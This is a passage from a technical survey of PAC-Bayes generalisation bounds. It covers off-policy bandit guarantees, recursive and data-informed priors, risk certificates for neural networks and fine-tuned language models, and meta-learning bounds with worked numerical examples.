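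Flynn and colleagues found the same ranking in experiments with 2 to 50 actions. The kl version gave the highest guarantees, and choosing the policy that maximised its guarantee also led to the highest actual rewards. All the guarantees fell quickly as the number of actions grew, but those based on ranges fell fastest.

When the old policy rarely chose some actions, a few weighted rewards become very large. The learner can cap the weights at a level fixed in advance. Capping makes the estimated reward too low on average, so a lower limit on the capped reward is also a lower limit on the true one. In the experiments, capping could improve both the guarantee and the learned policy when the old policy favoured some actions, but it didn't help when all actions were equally likely.

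Flynn and colleagues then combined the kl version, capping and a prior learned from half of the records to train neural networks. They turned four classification data sets into bandit problems where the action is a predicted label and the reward is 1 if the label is right. On PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits, the learned policy had an expected reward of 0.94 and a guarantee of 0.91. When the old policy had chosen labels uniformly, the guarantees were higher than those of two methods that kept a separate test set. When the old policy was already informed, the guarantees were higher than those of both methods on three data sets and about equal to that of one of them on the fourth.

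### Guarantees that hold in every round

A bound for a fixed number of rounds isn't guaranteed to hold if someone watches the results and stops when they look good. The bandit papers handled this with a union bound, giving round i a share δ/(i(i+1)) of the allowed failure probability δ. The shares sum to δ, but the small share at round 10,000 adds 18.4 to the divergence in the numerator.

Ville's inequality avoids this extra term. If a gambler starts with one unit of money, can't go into debt, and plays only fair or unfavourable games, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. Markov's inequality bounds this probability only for a single round. In the Bernstein proof, exp(λM_i(h) − (e−2)λ²V_i(h)) behaves like the gambler's money, because it starts at 1 and its expected value after the next round, given the past, is at most its current value. This remains true when it is averaged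 over hypotheses under a fixed prior. Using Ville's inequality instead of Markov's therefore makes the bound hold for all rounds and all posteriors at once. The bound also holds at any stopping time, which is a round where the learner decides to stop based on what it has seen so far.

According to Flynn and colleagues, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas turned this approach into a general method in 2023 and derived versions of the Hoeffding–Azuma, kl and Bernstein bounds that hold in all rounds. Haddouche and Guedj proved a similar bound that replaces the known range with squared differences and variances, so it also covers losses with no upper limit.

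A fixed λ still limits how useful such a bound is over time. In the Hoeffding–Azuma version with ranges of width 1, the average penalty never falls below λ/8, however many rounds follow. Using a grid of λ values removes this limit but makes the bound slightly looser. In 2015, Balsubramani had already proved a bound whose extra term grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, but it holds only from some later round onwards.

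In these bounds the prior doesn't depend on the data. In Haddouche and Guedj's work on online PAC-Bayes learning (2022), the learner can choose a new prior π_i before each example i and a new posterior ρ_i after it. The prior may depend on all earlier examples, so it can be the previous posterior. This is valid because, given the past, π_i is fixed when example i arrives. The result bounds the sum of the expected losses, each given the past, and doesn't require independent examples. But the divergences KL(ρ_i‖π_i) add up over the rounds, so even a divergence of 0.01 per round totals 100 after 10,000 rounds.

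## Where may the prior come from, and what does learning it cost?

In Haddouche and Guedj's online bounds, the prior can be updated as data arrive, but the guarantee covers the total loss of a sequence of posteriors. A user with one task and one sample usually wants a guarantee for the final posterior alone. A tight bound requires a prior close to that posterior, but the learner must choose the prior without the data used to evaluate the bound. This is hard because the best information about where good hypotheses lie is in the sample.

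An uninformed prior does not depend on the sample. For a neural network, it is typically a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights. The bound can then be computed on all m examples, but training moves the weights far from their initial values, so the divergence is large.

### Splitting the sample

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed a simple alternative in 2007, as Wu and colleagues recount in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*. The learner splits the sample S into S₁ and S₂, builds the prior from S₁ and computes the bound on S₂. Given S₁, the prior does not depend on S₂, so the standard proof applies. Such a prior is called data-informed. The posterior may depend on both parts, but only the examples in S₂ count towards m in the bound.

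The split helps only if it reduces the divergence enough. The earlier classifier made 2% mistakes on 10,000 examples, with a divergence of 50 and a PAC-Bayes-kl bound of 0.039. If the learner uses half of the examples to learn the prior, the divergence must fall below about 21 before the bound improves. At a divergence of 5 the bound is 0.032, and even at zero it is 0.029. Ambroladze and colleagues found that giving up S₁ did not always help.

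The learner can also let each half supply a prior for the other. Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj show in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* how to combine the two directions for PAC-Bayes-kl. If π₁ comes from the first half and π₂ from the second, then with probability at least 1−δ,

kl(L̂(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π₁) + KL(ρ‖π₂) + ln(2m/δ)) / m.

The denominator is the full m again, but the numerator now has two divergences. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 10 from each prior, the right side is 0.0033, compared with 0.0036 for a single split, and the difference comes only from the logarithm.

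### Adding a reference predictor

Mhammedi and colleagues also found a second use for S₁. Besides the prior, the learner trains a single reference predictor h* on it and writes

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − L(h*)] + L(h*).

Both terms are then estimated on S₂. The bound on the first term, the excess loss, contains the divergence, but a Bernstein or split-kl bound can exploit the low variance when ρ and h* mostly make the same mistakes. The second term involves a single hypothesis fixed before S₂ was used, so its bound contains no divergence.

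Suppose that S₂ has 5,000 examples, the divergence is 100, and both the posterior ρ and the reference are wrong on 20% of cases. Only the posterior is wrong on 1% of cases, and only the reference is wrong on another 1%. With δ = 0.05, applying PAC-Bayes-kl directly to ρ gives a bound of 0.291. The bound for the reference is 0.216 and the split-kl bound for the excess loss is 0.046. Their sum is 0.262, so bounding the two parts separately can be tighter even when neither predictor is accurate.

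Mhammedi and colleagues tested a bound that combines two-way priors with reference predictors on logistic regression, and compared it with PAC-Bayes-kl using an uninformed prior and the full sample. On the Adult data set, with 24,130 examples and a test error of 0.168, their bound was 0.195 and PAC-Bayes-kl gave 0.234. On Mushroom, with 6,500 examples, the bounds were 0.018 and 0.055. But their bound was looser on the two smallest data sets. With 560 examples, it was 0.185 and PAC-Bayes-kl gave 0.159. With 244 examples, it was 0.521, above the 0.5 error rate of random guessing, and PAC-Bayes-kl gave 0.411.

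### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Another drawback of splitting the sample is that the bound does not reflect how much data went into the prior. A prior built from 30,000 examples is presumably more trustworthy than one built from 30, but the bound depends only on S₂. If a learner updated its prior ten times, its bound would be based on the last batch alone. In Bayesian inference, by contrast, the posterior from one batch can be used as the prior for the next without losing information.

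Wu and colleagues solve much of this problem by using the prior itself as the reference. Subtracting γL(π) from the loss of the posterior and adding it back gives

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − γL(π)] + γL(π),

where L(π) is the expected loss of a randomized classifier that draws its hypotheses from π, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The last term has the same form as the left side, so the learner can bound it in the same way.

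The gain comes from the two roles of π. In the bracketed term, which is the excess loss, π is the prior for ρ. The learner builds π from S₁ only and tests this term on S₂. In the last term, π is a posterior relative to an uninformed prior π₀. A posterior may depend on the data used to test it, as long as the bound includes the divergence KL(π‖π₀), so the learner can test L(π) on the whole sample S. The earlier method's bound has no such divergence for the reference h*, so the learner can test h* only on S₂.

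The factor γ means the new bound can improve on the old one even when the bound on the excess loss is positive. If B is the bound on L(π) and E is the bound on the excess loss, the new bound is E + γB, which is lower than B only if γ is less than 1 − E/B. With γ = 1, E would have to be negative. A smaller γ reduces the contribution of the old bound but increases the excess loss. The learner must fix γ without looking at S₂, or try a grid of values with a union bound.

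To estimate the excess loss, the learner draws a hypothesis h′ from π for every test example and records the loss of h minus γ times the loss of h′. With the zero-one loss, the difference can be −γ, 0, 1−γ or 1, so Wu and colleagues needed a split-kl bound that handles more than three values.

### Three steps, one sample

The learner can apply the decomposition to L(π) as well. Suppose it splits 60,000 examples into batches S₁, S₂ and S₃ of 15,000, 15,000 and 30,000, and sets γ = 1/2 throughout. It builds π₁ from the first batch, uses π₁ as the prior for π₂, and uses π₂ as the prior for the final posterior ρ. Expanding twice gives

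L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − ½L(π₂)] + ½[L(π₂) − ½L(π₁)] + ¼L(π₁).

| Term | Weight | New distribution may use | Batches that test the term | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L(π₁) | 1/4 | S₁ | S₁, S₂, S₃ | 60,000 |
| L(π₂) − ½L(π₁) | 1/2 | S₁, S₂ | S₂, S₃ | 45,000 |
| L(ρ) − ½L(π₂) | 1 | S₁, S₂, S₃ | S₃ | 30,000 |

Each of the three bounds gets a third of δ. The divergences are usually largest in the early steps, when the priors are still poor, but the early terms have smaller weights and more test examples. By the last step, the prior is good and the divergence is small.

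The learner can also plan for the later tests when it builds π₁. It can measure the loss only on S₁, but π₁ will be tested on 60,000 examples, so the learner can put 60,000 in the denominator of its training objective and move π₁ further from π₀ than 15,000 examples would justify.

The phrase "no information loss" in the paper's title is true of the evidence about the priors. But only the last batch is available to test the final excess loss, so it helps to keep that batch large.

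### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues compared the four approaches on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of 60,000 training images of clothing in ten categories. All methods used Gaussian distributions over a neural network's weights. The informed methods used half of the images to learn the prior. The recursive runs used γ = 1/2 and batches that mostly doubled in size, the last containing 30,000 images. The table gives averages over five runs.

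| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Data-informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Data-informed prior and excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 steps | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
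| Recursive, 6 steps | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.255 |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

The data-informed prior tightened the bound but made the classifier slightly worse. On MNIST, it cut the divergence between the posterior and the prior from about 1,400 to about 24. But training the prior by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound on half of the data kept it close to its random starting point, and the posterior then stayed close to the prior.

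With eight steps, the recursion gave the lowest test error and the tightest bound on both data sets. Details of the MNIST run follow.

| Step | New images | Test images | Divergence per test image | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 60,000 | 0.009 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 469 | 59,532 | 0.031 | 0.421 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 937 | 59,063 | 0.013 | 0.336 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 1,875 | 58,125 | 0.005 | 0.267 | 0.120 |
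| 5 | 3,750 | 56,250 | 0.002 | 0.217 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 7,500 | 52,500 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 0.104 |
| 7 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 0.0008 | 0.166 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.0006 | 0.158 | 0.097 |

After three steps the learner had trained on only 1,875 images, and its test error was already below that of the excess-loss method. The first bound, 0.612, is poor, but seven halvings reduce its contribution to the final bound to 0.005. The bound on the last excess loss, 0.074, makes up nearly half of the final bound, and half of the bound from step 7 makes up the rest. With γ = 1/2, if the excess bound stays at 0.074, the total approaches 0.148, so more steps of the same kind would improve it little. Wu and colleagues leave better choices of γ and of the batch sizes to future work.

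The two-step recursion has a lower test error than the excess-loss method but a looser bound, although both split the data in half. On MNIST, the recursion's first distribution π₁ has a bound of 0.370. The recursion's final bound is half of that plus 0.136 for the excess loss, which gives 0.321. The excess-loss method starts from an ordinary trained network, whose bound is 0.029, and adds 0.162 for the excess loss, which gives about 0.19.

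The reference network alone therefore has a far better guarantee than any randomized classifier in the table. Its bound is 0.029 on MNIST and 0.145 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.158 and 0.242 for the eight-step recursion. A user who only wanted a certified classifier would only need to train a network on half of the images and test it on the other half. The experiment shows that recursion improves PAC-Bayes learning when every step includes the divergence in its training objective, but not that recursion gives a better guarantee than a test set.

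### Why other certificates are much lower

Other PAC-Bayes certificates for MNIST are also far below 0.158. John Langford and Rich Caruana used PAC-Bayes bounds for small neural networks in 2001, and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy revived the idea in 2017. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy searched for the posterior that minimises the bound and got a non-vacuous result for a randomized three-layer network on MNIST.

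In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained networks with several such objectives. Their re-implementation of Dziugaite and Roy's objective, with a prior centred at random weights, gave a certificate of 0.330 for a fully connected network. A tighter objective lowered it only to 0.316. Learning the prior's centre from half of the training images lowered it much more.

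| Network | Centre of the prior | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random weights | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Fully connected | Learned from half of the data | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Convolutional | Random weights | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional | Learned from half of the data | 0.010 | 0.016 |

Wu and colleagues also used 30,000 images to train their prior, with similar networks on MNIST, but their bound was 0.408. The main difference is how the two groups trained the prior. Wu and colleagues minimised a PAC-Bayes bound, which penalises every move away from the random starting point. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues minimised the ordinary training loss without that penalty. This is allowed because the final bound depends on the divergence between the posterior and the learned prior, not on how far the prior moved from the random weights. They found that the prior easily overfits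 its half of the data, so they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) also reports that regularising the prior was important and that the certificates were consistently tight on six data sets.

Fitting the posterior adds little to such a prior. For the convolutional network, the divergence was about 0.0001 per example, and the randomized classifier had the same test error as the network at the centre of the prior (0.0104). The certificate is therefore close to a test-set bound on 30,000 held-out images. If the central network misclassifies 1.04% of those images, an ordinary kl bound on its error is about 0.012, lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.016.

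Ordinary training suits the first step of the recursion less well because it would move π₁ far from π₀, and the bound on L(π₁) includes the divergence between them. That bound could then be vacuous, and with γ = 1/2, half of its value would be added to the next bound. The learner could avoid this by setting γ to 0 at that step, but the recursion would then reduce to using a data-informed prior.

In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy instead used the same data for the prior and the bound, and added a correction based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report that the tightest certificate from this method on MNIST was 0.21, for a classifier with a test error of 0.12. For a classifier with a test error of 0.06, the certificate was 0.65. The privacy property also held only in the limit as training time went to infinity.

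Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of a network on a tenth of the MNIST training images and found that those with lower PAC-Bayes certificates tended to have lower test errors. They could therefore use the certificate to choose settings such as the learning rate, without a separate validation set. Strictly, such a search needs a union bound, but even 42 million combinations would add only about 0.0006 to the right side of PAC-Bayes-kl.

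The certificate is not always a good training objective, though. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the convolutional network with a random prior and almost removed the divergence from the objective, the test error fell from 0.051 to 0.031, but the certificate rose from 0.217 to 0.282.

### Large networks and language models

For networks with billions of weights, most recent work measures complexity in bits. If a fixed code can describe the hypothesis h in C bits, the prior can give h a probability of roughly 2^(−C). A posterior that puts all its probability on h then has a divergence of about C·ln 2 from the prior. The bound covers a single deterministic model, but the description has to be short for the bound to be tight.

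One option is to compress the whole model. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did this in 2024 for LLaMA2, a large language model from Meta. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* points out that their guarantee is for versions with weights rounded to 2 bits. It does not necessarily hold for the original model.

The alternative is to treat the pretrained model as fixed and describe only what later training changes. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. Leaving out smaller corrections, the guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus

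√( (C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

With 456,285 mathematics problems and δ = 0.05, an update of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) lowers the guarantee by about 8 percentage points, and an update of a million bits lowers it by 87 points.

Training such a tiny update directly works poorly, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a larger update, which does not enter the bound. They then used the resulting model as a teacher for a student with very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average almost 15,000 times more compressible. Without the teacher, the guarantees were 15% lower on average.

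A language model's answers are random, and their distribution depends on the hypothesis. The usual proof doesn't allow for this dependence, so Zhu and colleagues drew the random numbers used to generate the answers from a fixed distribution beforehand. The prompt, the hypothesis and these numbers together determine the answer, so the numbers become part of the data.

The guarantees covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the untuned model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The guarantees apply only to new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. Nobody has shown that such small updates are enough for models hundreds of times larger. The proof also requires the pretrained model to be independent of the training problems, which is hard to verify for public data sets because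 the pretraining data may include their problems.

A prompt is another small object that can be learned. With a uniform prior over prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, every prompt has a divergence of 576, and McAllester's penalty with 1,000 examples is 0.54. If a better prior gave each token of the chosen prompt a probability of 1/10, the divergence would be 115 and the penalty 0.25. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the general point that uninformative priors can give vacuous bounds when data are scarce, and that more informative priors can tighten them.

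For ordinary text prediction, the guarantees are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.8 bits, compared with a measured loss of 7.4 bits and 15.6 bits for random guessing. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound is 20.1 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the loss from random guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.6 bits, compared with 6.4 measured and 18.0 for random guessing.

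All the compressed and randomized models differ from the network that a user would deploy. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certify the deployed network by training a simpler surrogate that has a good bound, then counting how often the two models give different labels on fresh unlabelled data. The deployed network's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

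They applied this to a network with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A PAC-Bayes surrogate gave a bound of 28.1%, half of it from disagreement. The best surrogate gave 17.4%, but it was trained on a random subset of the data, and its own guarantee was a test-set bound computed on the rest. The method is useful when labels are scarce. In this experiment, the 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had labels, which the method did not use. If the deployed network had an error rate of 5.8% on those images, testing it on them directly would give a bound of about 6.6%.

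### One distribution for every batch

The recursion can use old batches because every batch comes from the same distribution. The two copies of γL(π) cancel only if they refer to the same expected loss. If S₁ holds handwritten digits and S₂ holds clothing, a bound on L(π) from the digits gives no information about the loss of π on clothing, so adding it to an excess loss measured on clothing guarantees nothing for either task. Wu and colleagues do suggest testing the method on data from a single distribution that arrive in batches. They also expect that the martingale bounds, which update the posterior while keeping the prior fixed, could be combined with the recursion by updating posteriors between changes of prior.

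Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, extended the recursion to reinforcement learning for simulated walking robots. Because successive moments in an episode depend on each other, the researchers trained a policy, froze it, ran it for several new episodes and thinned the recorded returns to get approximately independent data. More steps of recursion made the certificates much tighter. The data still come from one policy in one environment, so the extension handles dependence within an episode but not a change of task.

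When the task changes, the old data can still help to choose the prior. If they are independent of the new sample, the learner can use them without any correction, and all m new examples can go into the bound. But the old examples don't count towards m, and the learner can't tell from the bound for one new task whether the same prior will suit the next one.

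## How can a prior learned on old tasks carry a guarantee to a new one?

Suppose an education authority has exam results from 100 schools and expects more schools to join. It could use these results to build a prior that helps to predict results at the next school. Once that school's data arrive, an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound will show how well the prior worked there. A guarantee before then requires an assumption about how new schools relate to old ones. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, assumed that the same unknown process generates old and new tasks. This let them use the single-task proof twice, once with whole tasks as the observations and once with the examples within each task. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, credit this work with the first formal PAC-Bayes account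 of meta-learning.

### The task environment

The assumption comes from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000). A task environment is an unknown probability distribution over tasks. The n training tasks are drawn independently from it, and the learner sees only a sample of m examples from each. Future tasks come from the same environment. One of Baxter's examples is character recognition, where each task is to tell one character, such as "A", from all others. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations would help with all these tasks, including those for characters the learner hasn't seen. In an experiment of this kind, Baxter and Bartlett trained a distance measure on 400 Japanese characters, then used it to learn 2,600 new ones.

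Tasks from the same environment don't necessarily have anything in common. Pentina (2016), in *Theoretical Foundations of Multi-Task and Lifelong Learning*, gives the example of an environment in which all possible tasks are equally likely. The observed tasks would then very likely hold no useful information about the next one. A guarantee can still be valid in such an environment, but it will be weak, because no prior suits most of the tasks.

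Baxter's learner chooses a set of hypotheses from a family of such sets, aiming for one that contains a good hypothesis for most tasks. Baxter proved that results on the observed tasks carry over to new ones if both n and m are large enough. But for an accuracy of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 130,000 tasks with 6,400 examples each, even for the simplest family. These requirements depend on the richness of the whole family, as in VC theory. Pentina and Lampert wanted a bound that also depends on the data and the learning algorithm, so that a learner could minimise it.

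### A distribution over priors

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound requires a fixed prior π, so the learner can't find a good prior by minimising the bound over both π and the posterior ρ. It also can't build the prior from part of the new task's sample, because that sample doesn't exist yet.

Pentina and Lampert instead treat the prior as something to learn, much like a hypothesis. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a hyperprior 𝒫, a distribution over priors. After seeing the n samples, it chooses a hyperposterior 𝒬, another distribution over priors. In the school example, each prior could be a Gaussian centred at a different set of weights. The hyperprior would spread over many centres, and the hyperposterior would concentrate on those that suit the observed schools.

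The learner also needs a fixed algorithm that takes a sample S and a prior π and returns a posterior, written ρ(S,π). For a new task, it draws π from 𝒬 and runs this algorithm on the new sample. Three averages describe the results:

- the transfer risk L(𝒬) is the expected loss of ρ(S,π) on a new task, averaged over new tasks, their samples S and priors π drawn from 𝒬;
- the expected multi-task risk L̃(𝒬) is the average expected loss of the posteriors ρ_i = ρ(S_i,π) on the n observed tasks, again averaged over π drawn from 𝒬;
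- the empirical multi-task risk L̂(𝒬) is the same average with the empirical loss on each sample S_i.

The learner wants a low transfer risk but can compute only the empirical multi-task risk. Under the transfer risk, the learner also gets a training sample from the new task, and this sample must come from the same process as the old ones. If the old schools each supplied 100 students, the guarantee doesn't cover a new school that supplies only five.

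The transfer risk is also an average over tasks. Baxter points out that a good average doesn't rule out very bad results on some tasks, but Markov's inequality limits how common they are. If the average loss is 0.1, at most a fifth of new tasks can have a loss of 0.5 or more. This limit may not be enough for some uses, such as Pentina's example of an autonomous robot that could break after failing at a single task.

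### The two-level bound

Pentina and Lampert proved that with probability at least 1−δ, for all hyperposteriors 𝒬 at once,

L(𝒬) ≤ L̂(𝒬) + [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2/δ) + 1/8]/√n + [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σ E_𝒬[KL(ρ_i‖π)] + ln(2/δ)]/(n√m) + 1/(8√m).

The sum runs over the n observed tasks, and E_𝒬 is the average over priors drawn from 𝒬. The loss must lie between 0 and 1. The term with √n in the denominator accounts for uncertainty about the environment, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the observed tasks. The learner can compute everything on the right-hand side, so it can search for the hyperposterior that minimizes the bound.

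When the samples differ in size, m is their harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the 1/m_i. For two tasks with 10 and 1,000 examples, this is 19.8, far below the ordinary average of 505. Every task counts equally in the multi-task risk, so a large sample from one school can't make up for a tiny one from another.

### One lemma, used twice

The proof relies on a slightly more general form of the Hoeffding version of the PAC-Bayes bound. Let X₁, …, X_l be independent observations, which may come from different distributions. Let f be any object that the learner could choose, and let g_k(f,X_k) be a score that lies in a range of width c_k. Fix a distribution μ over the objects and a positive number λ. Then with probability at least 1−δ, for all distributions ν over the objects at once,

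E_ν[Σ (E[g_k(f,X_k)] − g_k(f,X_k))] ≤ (KL(ν‖μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ + (λ/8)·Σ c_k².

The proof follows the same four steps as for a single task, and those steps do not require f to be a hypothesis or X_k to be a single example.

In the first use, the objects are priors and the observations are whole tasks, each together with its sample. The score of a prior π on task i is the expected loss of ρ(S_i,π), divided by n. These scores add up to the expected multi-task risk, and their expectations add up to the transfer risk. There are n scores with ranges of width 1/n, so the sum of the squared widths is 1/n. Setting μ = 𝒫, ν = 𝒬 and λ = √n, and allowing a failure probability of δ/2, gives

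L(𝒬) ≤ L̃(𝒬) + [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2/δ) + 1/8]/√n.

The learner can't compute these scores because they contain expected losses. The lemma still applies, since it only requires the scores to be bounded and independent for a fixed π.

The second use replaces the expected losses with empirical ones. The tasks are now fixed, and the observations are all nm examples, which are independent but have different distributions in different tasks. The object is a prior and one hypothesis per task, (π, h₁, …, h_n). The score for an example from task i is the loss of h_i on that example, divided by nm.

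The two distributions over these objects are as follows. To draw from μ, pick π from the hyperprior 𝒫 and then pick all n hypotheses from π. To draw from ν, pick π from the hyperposterior 𝒬 and then pick each h_i from the posterior ρ_i. The first distribution doesn't use the data, so the lemma applies even though the learner has adapted the prior to those same data. The divergence between the two splits into

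KL(ν‖μ) = KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σ E_𝒬[KL(ρ_i‖π)].

The sum of the squared widths is now 1/(nm). With λ = n√m and the other half of δ, the lemma bounds L̃(𝒬) − L̂(𝒬) by the last two terms of the theorem. Adding the two inequalities completes the proof.

A shared prior can help because of how the divergence splits. Zakerinia and Lampert note that the term for adapting the prior is counted only once for all n tasks. Suppose each task has a divergence of 10 under a fixed prior and 2 under the learned prior, and KL(𝒬‖𝒫) = 5. For 100 tasks, the total falls from 1,000 to 205. For a single task, it falls only from 10 to 7, and 5 of that 7 comes from adapting the prior. Baxter found a similar pattern for neural networks that share features across tasks. The number of examples needed per task is of order a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right features are already known and b measures the complexity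 of the possible feature sets.

### More tasks or more examples?

The table shows what the theorem adds to the empirical multi-task risk when KL(𝒬‖𝒫) = 5 for the hyperposterior, the average divergence per task is 2, and δ = 0.05.

| Tasks n | Examples per task m | Environment term | Terms within tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
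| 10,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

With 100 tasks of 100 examples each, the bound is vacuous even if the learner fits every sample perfectly. Collecting 100 times as many examples from the same tasks barely helps, because each task counts as only one observation of the environment, however large its sample. Spreading the same million examples over 10,000 tasks reduces the bound from 0.90 to 0.30.

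If only the number of tasks n grows, the environment term goes to zero, but the average divergence per task, divided by √m, remains. With m = 100 examples per task, the total can't fall below 0.21, because the learner has learned the environment but must use only 100 examples to choose a hypothesis for each task. If only m grows, the terms within tasks vanish, but the environment term stays at 0.88 for n = 100, because the learner has learned each task perfectly but has seen only 100 draws from the environment. So the gap between transfer risk and empirical risk is guaranteed to close only if both n and m grow, as in Baxter's theorem.

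These calculations keep the divergences fixed. In practice, a posterior trained on 10,000 examples would probably move further from the prior than one trained on 100, so the benefit of larger samples would be somewhat smaller than in the table.

### The cost of a fixed λ

Much of the penalty comes from the proof's choice of λ, not from a lack of data. For a general λ, the first use of the lemma adds

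(KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

With 100 tasks, the best λ is 83, which gives a penalty of 0.21. Pentina and Lampert use λ = √n = 10, which gives 0.88. Their choice would be ideal only if KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2/δ) were 1/8, but ln(2/δ) alone is always above 0.69. In the second use, the best λ is about 4,090 instead of 1,000, which reduces the penalty from 0.22 to 0.10. Using the best λ in both places reduces the total penalty for n = m = 100 from 1.10 to 0.31, so the bound is no longer vacuous if the empirical risk is low. For n = m = 10,000, the total falls from 0.11 to 0.03.

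As with a single task, the learner must either fix λ in advance or use a union bound over a grid of values. Alquier shows that the union bound adds only the logarithm of the number of values to the divergence. The learner could try the powers of two from 1 to 512 in the first use and from 1 to 65,536 in the second. The total is then 0.35, close to the ideal 0.31.

With λ fixed, the bound is linear in the divergences, which for Gaussian distributions are quadratic in the weights, so the learner's objective is easy to minimise. Later methods often leave values like λ for the user to set. For example, PACOH, which *Privacy-Aware Collaborative and Distributed Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on, has one regularisation parameter for the tasks and another for the level above them.

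### Learning a shared weight vector

Pentina and Lampert turned the bound into two algorithms for linear predictors. A linear predictor multiplies each of d input features by a weight and adds the results. In regression, this sum ⟨w,x⟩ is the prediction, and in classification its sign is the predicted class.

The first algorithm suits tasks whose best weights are small variations on a common vector. Every prior is a Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction, so it is determined by its centre p. The hyperprior on p is a Gaussian centred at zero with variance σ. The hyperposterior on p is a Gaussian with variance 1 centred at a vector v, so learning it means finding v.

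Within each task, the algorithm is ridge regression pulled towards p instead of towards zero. It finds the w that minimises

‖w − p‖² + (C/m)·Σ (y_j − ⟨w,x_j⟩)²,

where C sets the weight of the data, and then uses a Gaussian with variance 1 around this w as the posterior. The solution has the form w = A_i p + b_i, where A_i and b_i depend only on C and the sample from task i.

Suppose that there is only one feature, which always equals 1, so the predictor gives every student at a school the same mark. The solution is then

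w = (p + Cȳ)/(1 + C),

where ȳ is the school's average mark. With C = 1, a prior centre of 0.5 and an average mark of 0.7, the predicted mark is 0.6. A larger C would bring it closer to 0.7.

Inserting the Gaussian divergences into the bound, and leaving out everything that doesn't depend on v, gives the objective

L̂(v) + (1/√n + 1/(n√m))·‖v‖²/(2σ) + (1/(2n√m))·Σ ‖A_i v + b_i − v‖².

The first term measures how well the solutions for the observed tasks fit their samples when learning starts from v. The second keeps v close to the centre of the hyperprior. In the third, A_i v + b_i is the solution for task i when learning starts from v, so the sum measures how far the solutions move from v. In the example with one feature, the first and third terms are smallest when v is the mean of the schools' average marks, and the second pulls v slightly towards zero.

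Adaptive ridge regression, an older method, also pulls the weights for new tasks towards a common vector, but it uses the plain average of the weights learned on earlier tasks. The bound replaces this rule of thumb with an optimisation that chooses the vector.

In practice, a user would want a single predictor instead of a random one, so Pentina and Lampert use the weights A v + b on a new task. As with the weighted majority vote, this predictor's error is at most twice that of the randomized one, so the bound on its error is twice as large.

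### Learning a shared subspace

The second algorithm allows the tasks' weight vectors to differ widely, as long as they all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. If the school data have 28 features but three combinations of them are enough, the algorithm has to learn only three weights for a new school. The old tasks can help find those combinations.

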